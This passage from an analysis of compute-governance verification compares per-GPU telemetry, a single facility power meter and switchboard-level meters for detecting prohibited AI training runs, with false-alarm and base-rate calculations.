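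*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting suits large training runs better than most security breaches, because a verifier loses little by observing for an extra hour when a run takes months.

### Many sensors or one meter

Moving the sensor from the chips to the building's electrical input greatly reduces the number of decisions. The table applies the published error rates to a site with 100,000 GPUs and no prohibited training:

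| | Telemetry from every GPU | One facility meter |
|---|---|---|
| Windows per day | 576 million | 288 |
| False flags per day | About 17.6 million | About 3 |
| Training that the tests covered | Jobs on one to eight GPUs | Runs that dominate a site |
| Source of the error rates | Measurements | Simulation |

A facility power meter raises few false alarms mostly because it involves one test of the whole site instead of a separate test for each of 100,000 GPUs. This also makes a single workload harder to detect, because its power draw is mixed with the rest of the site's. Sensors on the chips could detect a 1,000-GPU run that accounts for 1% of the site's power, but nobody has shown that a facility meter could.

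Base rates still matter when a verifier monitors many sites. If one site in 100 is running prohibited training, and a meter detects 96% of training windows and falsely flags 1% of the others, about half of its flags would be correct. The running test, at 1 false alarm in 1,000 sites, would do much better if its model of permitted work fit every site. A regular batch job that the model doesn't account for could still set off the alarm every day. There would be few such errors, but each would cast suspicion on a whole datacenter.

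Meters on the switchboards are a possible compromise. At Meta's site, each of the 60 main switchboards supplies roughly 1,400 GPUs. If each switchboard had a running test with a false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000, the expected total would be 0.06 false alarms. A 1,000-GPU run could dominate one switchboard's load, but it would be diluted again if its racks were spread over many switchboards. An alarm would narrow the search to about 1,400 GPUs, few enough for inspectors to check a sample with current probes.
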